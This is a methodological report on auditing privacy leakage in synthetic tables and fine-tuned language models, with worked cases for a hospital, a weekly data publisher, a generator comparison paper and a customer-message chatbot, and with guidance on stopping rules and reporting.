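*Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables* (Tapre, 2026) calculates how many people such tests need. Tapre is developing a commercial "release gate", software that automatically passes or blocks a synthetic table. If the attacker guesses correctly for 38% of holdout patients and the hospital accepts an extra risk of up to 5%, the test needs about 5,300 patients from each half. With fewer, a harmless table would often fail. The hospital's earlier test used 2,000. The hospital should set aside 5,300 patients from each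 half for the final test and use the remaining 4,700 while building the table.

The main supporting measure is a membership attack, scored separately for each group of patients. Tapre shows why an overall score isn't enough. In one of its experiments, the released table contained every training record from a class that made up 3% of the training data, and was otherwise harmless. A distance attack found all 741 exposed people, but the overall score stayed within a 5% tolerance because a group that size can add only about three percentage points to the overall true positive rate. The hospital's epilepsy patients make up 2% of its table, so an overall score could miss all of them.

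But small groups are hard to test. At a false positive rate of 1% and a tolerance of 5%, Tapre calculates that a harmless group needs at least 152 members to pass reliably. The hospital's 200 epilepsy patients are enough at this tolerance but not at 3%, which requires 296. In a group with fewer than 49 members, a leak at the limit will often produce no hits, so the hospital should report groups that small as "not assessed". It can test the patient from Bhutan separately by retraining the generator with and without that patient.

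The hospital should also check that a harmless table would pass. Tapre's gate blocked every table that leaked, but two of its three versions also blocked every harmless table, and the other left between 6 and 14 checks undecided each time. One cause was the number of checks. In a later simulation with 54 checks, a rule that blocked a table at any sign of a leak passed only 13 of 50 harmless tables. Correcting for the number of checks raised this to 47. The hospital can build a harmless table by training a generator on 5,000 of its holdout patients. It can then run the attack on the training half and the other 5,000 holdout patients, none of whom influenced the table.

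The hospital should write its stopping rule before the final test. *AuditLock* (2026), a procedure for auditing synthetic tables, is a useful model, because it fixes the intended use, the tolerances and the audit schedule in advance and asks only whether a named release is fit for a named use. The hospital's rule could be:

1. Publish if the upper confidence limit on the extra risk is below 5%, the attacker's confident guesses of a sensitive diagnosis are about as accurate for holdout patients as for training patients, and no group or individual test finds a leak.
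2. After a failure, change the columns or the generator once and repeat the whole test.
3. After a second failure, switch to differential privacy or give researchers supervised access instead of publishing.

The hospital's current table would fail, because the attacker's guesses of epilepsy were far more accurate for training patients and the nearest-row rule identified 200 of them. Replacing countries with regions would help the patient from Bhutan but probably not the other 199. Since the hospital can't withdraw a public table, the best remedy is to skip the second step and train AIM with a mu of 0.5 for each patient and a fixed public list of regions. The guarantee is then the main measure, and the hospital uses the attacks to check the software for faults.

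If an ordinary generator had passed, the evidence would have supported a claim like this: "We ran four attacks on 5,300 patients from the training data and 5,300 from outside it. An attacker who knew four facts about a patient guessed the diagnosis correctly for 39% of the first group and 38% of the second. We found no leak above 5% in any group of at least 152 patients. A stronger attack might do better." It would not have supported the claim "no patient can be identified", which Tapre also rules out.

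The main argument for skipping differential privacy is that it hides small groups from honest researchers as well as from attackers. A hospital that wants to support research on rare diseases could keep the ordinary generator and share the table only with people it can hold to account under a contract.

### A company that refreshes a huge table every week

Pathak and colleagues describe a data holder that distributes a new synthetic table every week, based on billions of changing records, and loses money with every delay. Shadow-model attacks are too slow for this case. When Pathak and colleagues timed one on the generator CTGAN, it took 18 to 21 hours on a 20-core machine to classify ten records.

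Suppose the company's table has 2 billion rows about 50 million customers. Its main measure should be differential privacy with the customer as the unit, because most customers appear in every table. An attacker can compare this week's table with last week's, so a test of one table can't show what the whole series reveals. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that each new dataset needs a new audit and that the data holder has to account for the combined leak. Differential privacy provides a rule for adding it up. If each table has a mu of 0.14, the limits grow like this:

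| Period | Tables | Total mu | Highest TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 | 0.14 | 1.4% |
| One year | 52 | 1.0 | 9.2% |
| Five years | 260 | 2.2 | 46% |

A guarantee for one weekly table would therefore be a poor measure of the privacy loss of a customer who stays for five years. The company has to choose a period and a limit on the total privacy loss over it, and stop or renegotiate when it reaches that limit. It could also train a new generator once a month and draw four weekly tables from it, since drawing more rows from a trained generator adds no privacy loss.

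The table is large enough for the noise to be tolerable. Suppose the company caps each customer at 40 rows and counts 100 pairs of columns every week. With a mu of 0.14, each count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 2,900. A count of 10 million would be off by about 0.03%, but a count of 10,000 would be off by 29%, so a client studying a small market segment would get poor data. Retraining also takes little compute, because generators such as MST and AIM use the real data only through these counts.

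The supporting measure is a fast weekly attack. The company keeps 100,000 random customers out of every table as non-members and picks 100,000 members at random. It scores both groups with the density method of Pathak and colleagues, combining the scores of each customer's rows. On datasets of up to about 900,000 records, the method took 30 to 90 minutes to calculate the distances and a few seconds to 15 minutes for the remaining steps.

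At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack flags 100 non-members. If the table leaks nothing, the attack should also flag about 100 members, and the guarantee allows about 160 on average. The company can set its alarm at 200 flagged members. Pathak and colleagues suggest that the true positive rate should not exceed 20 times the false positive rate, which would allow 2,000. Pure differential privacy with an epsilon of 3 would set the same limit, which is too lenient for a table published 52 times a year.

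Pathak and colleagues also read true positive rates of 0.1 and above from their curves at a false positive rate of one in a million, for a census table on which the attack's overall accuracy was no better than guessing. Those readings can't be right, because the test had only about 85,000 non-members, too few to measure such a low rate. The company's test can measure a false positive rate of 0.1% quite well, but not one much lower.

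Members and non-members must differ only in membership. In a simulation by Tapre, a distance attack raised a false alarm for 32% of harmless tables because the two groups had different shares of a rare class. The rate was about 5% when the groups had the same mix. Haney and colleagues add that regular releases help attackers, who can use old tables to learn what typical data look like. The weekly test should therefore also check whether customers who joined this week are closer to this week's table than to last week's.

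If the alarm goes off, the company should resend last week's table and examine the software. It shouldn't keep drawing new tables until one passes, because that is a form of filtering. It should also run a full privacy audit on a small invented dataset before using any new version of the software.

The company could then say: "Each customer has differential privacy with a total mu of 1.0 over the 52 tables published this year. No attack using all 52 can correctly identify a given customer more than 9.2% of the time at a false positive rate of 1%." It can also report epsilon to a client who wants it. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest a delta of 1/n^1.1 for n people, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for 50 million customers and gives a yearly epsilon of about 6.

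If a few clients under contract need accurate data on small segments, the company can reasonably use the fast attack as its main measure and leave out the noise. Pathak and colleagues designed their method for that situation. The company would then have evidence about each table but none about the series as a whole. If every table describes different people, the privacy losses don't accumulate, so each table could have a mu of 1.0, with a seventh of the noise.

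### A research paper that compares new generators

A research team wants to show that its generator leaks less than rival generators. Many papers use the average distance to the closest record for this, but that average is a poor guide to risk, as Yao and colleagues argued in *The DCR Delusion*.

The large number of other scores is itself a problem. Trudslev, Lissandrini and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Privacy Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Data Generation*, define 17 that the toolkit PrivEval uses. They warn that researchers often introduce a metric to assess a new generator, and that the metric then shares the generator's assumptions. Avatar's hidden rate is an example.

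Small differences in definition can also favour one generator over another. Two of the 17 metrics, ZCAP and GCAP, measure how well an attacker can infer a sensitive value from known columns. If no synthetic row exactly matches a person on the known columns, ZCAP gives that person a risk of 0, while GCAP uses the most similar rows. A generator that produces unrealistic rows therefore gets a good ZCAP score. An author who can choose among 17 metrics after seeing the results can probably find one that favours their generator.

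The main measure should be the success of the strongest available membership attack, reported as the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, on the same datasets and targets for every generator. To save time, the authors can use the same shadow models for every target. They draw 200 random halves of a pool of records and train each generator once on each half, so each record is in about 100 of the 200 training sets. If a run takes ten minutes, the 200 runs for one generator on one dataset take about 33 hours. This attack is weaker than one that trains 1,000 shadow models for a single person, but it covers everyone in the pool.

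No single attack suits every generator, so the authors should run several attacks and tune them equally hard against each generator, including their own. In Tapre's test, an attack that compares densities missed most of the fully exposed class in every dataset, while a distance attack found all of it. The test favoured the distance attack because the exposed rows were exact copies. Another kind of leak could reverse the result.

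The authors also need enough targets to tell the generators apart. Suppose the attack finds 2% of members for one generator and 3% for another. With 1,000 members each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so the ranking could be due to chance. With 10,000 each, the margin is about 0.4 points. Results also vary between training runs, so the authors should repeat the comparison with different random seeds.

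*An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports its privacy tests carefully. Its positive control was a table of copied records, on which the attack reached an AUC of 1, and its negative control used shuffled membership labels. On the main synthetic table, the average AUC was 0.498, and the paper limits its conclusion to the releases, candidates and attacks it tested. It also reports that no synthetic row matched any of the 9,000 training records, while nine matched holdout records by chance. But the test used only 993 non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would have meant wrongly flagging a single person as a member. All twenty repetitions used the same synthetic table, so they can't show how much another training run might have leaked.

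The comparison should also include data quality. When Tapre trained the neural generator TVAE on a table with a 3% rare class, the attacks found no leak, but the output contained at most two rows from that class. *PEARL* (2026), a framework for evaluating educational data, also points out that a release can pass a privacy screen after losing whole classes. The authors should compare generators at similar quality, or plot leakage against quality for several settings of each generator.

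The stopping rule is to fix the number of runs, targets and attack settings in advance, finish them all, and report a tie if the interval for the difference includes zero. Adding runs until the new generator scores better would bias the result. A supported claim would be: "On Adult, with 10,000 training records, the best of five attacks found 2% of members for our generator and 3% for CTGAN, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points." This result wouldn't support the broader claim that the generator "preserves privacy".

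ReMIA is a reasonable alternative when a paper covers many generators and datasets, as long as the authors also run shadow models on a few of them. If the new generator offers differential privacy, the authors should first provide the proof and a tight audit, then compare it with other private generators at the same mu and for the same privacy unit. That comparison is still incomplete, because research that Ponomareva and colleagues cite found that models with the same epsilon can leak very different amounts depending on batch size, learning rate and training time.

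### A language model fine-tuned on customer messages

A company fine-tunes a language model on messages from 50,000 customers and offers it through a chat interface. The most obvious harm is that one customer extracts another's address or account code. The main measure is therefore a search for planted secrets, which tests for this directly.

The company caps each customer at 20 messages. It then invents 1,000 customers, each with a random six-digit code, and adds their messages to the training data. Ponomareva and colleagues advise repeating each planted secret as often as the cap allows, to imitate a customer who mentions a code in every message. They also suggest a second set, repeated about four times as often, to imitate a secret that a small group shares. Some of the planted messages should look like real ones, because managers and regulators find realistic examples more convincing.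 Others should be strange, because a model often memorises strange text more readily.

The company then tries to make the model reveal the codes through the interface, with the output filter on and off, and uses the weights to measure the exposure of each code. If the model reveals none of the 1,000 codes, the company can be 95% confident that these prompts would extract fewer than 0.3% of such secrets. With only 100 codes, the limit would be 3%. About one of the 1,000 codes should reach an exposure of 10 bits by chance, so five or more would be a clear warning.

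The first supporting measure is differential privacy with the customer as the unit. For large language models, Ponomareva and colleagues consider an epsilon of 1 or below impractical, so the company might choose 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. This guarantee is weak against membership inference but much stronger for a secret that is hard to guess. With Gaussian noise, it corresponds to a mu of 1.67, and an attacker's chance of guessing a customer's six-digit code can rise from one in a million to at most about one in 1,000.

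Some ordinary training techniques break the guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend switching off *packing*, which joins short texts into one training example. They also warn against model components that make one customer's training signal depend on other customers' messages. Many programs shuffle the data but calculate epsilon as if they drew each batch at random, so the true epsilon can be up to four times the calculated value.

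The other supporting measures are a membership attack that compares the fine-tuned model with the original, and a filter that replaces names, addresses and numbers with invented ones before training. The filter will miss some details, so Ponomareva and colleagues treat it as an addition to differential privacy.

The company should launch the model only if it reveals no code with the filter off and fewer than five codes reach 10 bits. If the model fails, the company can train for fewer passes, lower the cap or add more noise, and repeat the test with new codes. It should also retest after any further training, even on harmless data, which can change what a model reveals. If the planted messages harm the model's answers, the company can train the customers' version without them, using the same settings. However, Ponomareva and colleagues prefer to test the model that goes into use.

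The evidence would support this claim: "We planted 1,000 secret codes, each in 20 training messages. In 200 attempts per code, the model revealed none of them, with the output filter on or off. We fine-tuned the model with customer-level differential privacy, with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. We did not test for paraphrased stories or secrets that many customers share."

Differential privacy should be the main measure if the company publishes the weights. If the company only wants the model to learn a polite tone, a good alternative is to train on invented messages instead of customers' messages. If it wants the model to remember individual customers, differential privacy won't help at any setting, because it works by preventing the model from learning about individuals.

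### When the measures disagree

If a table passes the distance test but an attack succeeds, the attack result normally takes precedence. The tester should first confirm that the attack fails on a harmless table and that nobody chose its threshold using the records it later scored. If both checks hold, the leak is real and the distance test missed it. The same applies when a table passes on its overall score but an attack succeeds on one group. Tapre tested a table whose rare-class rows came from the interpolation method SMOTE. The overall attack score was 98 out of 100, above the pass mark of 85, even though the attack had exposed about 16% of the rare class.

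When an attack fails and the generator has no privacy guarantee, the hospital knows only how large a leak the attack could have found, which the test with planted copies measures. If the attack can't detect fewer than 100 copied records, the hospital has to decide whether it would accept exposing 99 patients. It might accept that for a table it shares with one university, but it shouldn't for a public file.

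A large epsilon with a failed attack is harder to interpret. Ghasemizade and colleagues got this result with their student health data. Because each attack required many runs of the generator, they attacked only eight records, at an epsilon of 10. The attack did little better than guessing, so they called their recommended epsilon of 5 "fairly conservative".

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Even if the attack were perfect, finding no exposed person among eight random participants would rule out only an exposure rate above about 31%. Ghasemizade and colleagues instead chose eight records they had managed to link between two of the study's datasets, which makes the test somewhat more demanding. The guarantee still holds at an epsilon of 5, and it's the better reason to trust the release. The data holder should report the guarantee as the limit on leakage and the failed attack as weak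 supporting evidence, or run a proper audit to see how close the actual leakage comes to that limit.

A small epsilon can instead make the data useless. In the same study, the synthetic data at an epsilon of 1 reversed the real link between sleep and stress. Rather than raise epsilon until the data look good, the data holder can publish fewer columns, use broader categories or add more people, all of which make the counts larger relative to the noise. It can also offer a *verification server*, which statistical agencies have used and which *AuditLock* builds on. Researchers develop their analysis on the synthetic table, and the agency checks the result against the real data. Each answer reveals a little about the real data, so the agency should add noise and count the answers against the same privacy budget.

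### What to report

Readers need the following details to judge a privacy result. The examples come from the hospital's tests of its ordinary generator and from the AIM table that would replace it.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | What the attacker sees, knows and can run | The table, the software and four facts about each patient |
| Unit | Row, person or household, and any cap on rows | The patient, after merging duplicate records |
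| Targets | How many, how chosen, and which groups were too small | All 20,000 patients; groups below 49 not assessed |
| Attacks | Every attack tried, including failures, and how much tuning each had | Nearest row, density, counting queries, trained model |
| Controls | Holdout set, harmless table, planted leak and the smallest leak found | 10,000 holdout patients; attack needed 100 copied rows |
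| Result | TPR at a stated FPR, with counts and intervals | 200 of 10,000 members (1.7% to 2.3%); 10 of 10,000 non-members (0.05% to 0.18%) |
| Differential privacy | Epsilon, delta and mu; whether neighbouring datasets add or replace a person; steps outside the guarantee | Mu 0.5; epsilon 2 at a delta of 10⁻⁵; one patient added or removed; regions from a public list |
| Releases | Number so far, number planned and the total budget | One table; generator deleted |

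The report should also say who ran the tests and whether they profit from the result.

None of these items has an agreed limit. The panel of Pilgram and colleagues couldn't endorse a relative F1 score of 0.2, and it set no number for attribute disclosure. Tapre's 5% tolerance and the factor of 20 from Pathak and colleagues are their own suggestions. Ponomareva and colleagues call a guarantee with an epsilon above 10 meaningless by itself, but they base their limits on common practice rather than a calculation of harm.

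*SynQP* (2026), a benchmark for synthetic health data, compares both identity disclosure and membership risk with a "regulatory threshold" of 0.09. Pilgram and colleagues caution that the established thresholds come from identity disclosure, the chance of putting the right name on a record, and may not apply to synthetic data. A membership score of 0.08 and an identity score of 0.08 don't represent the same risk. EU regulators ask for an "insignificant" likelihood of re-identification but give no number. Without an agreed number, each data holder has to choose a limit before the test, explain it in terms of the harm to the people in the data, and publish it with the result.
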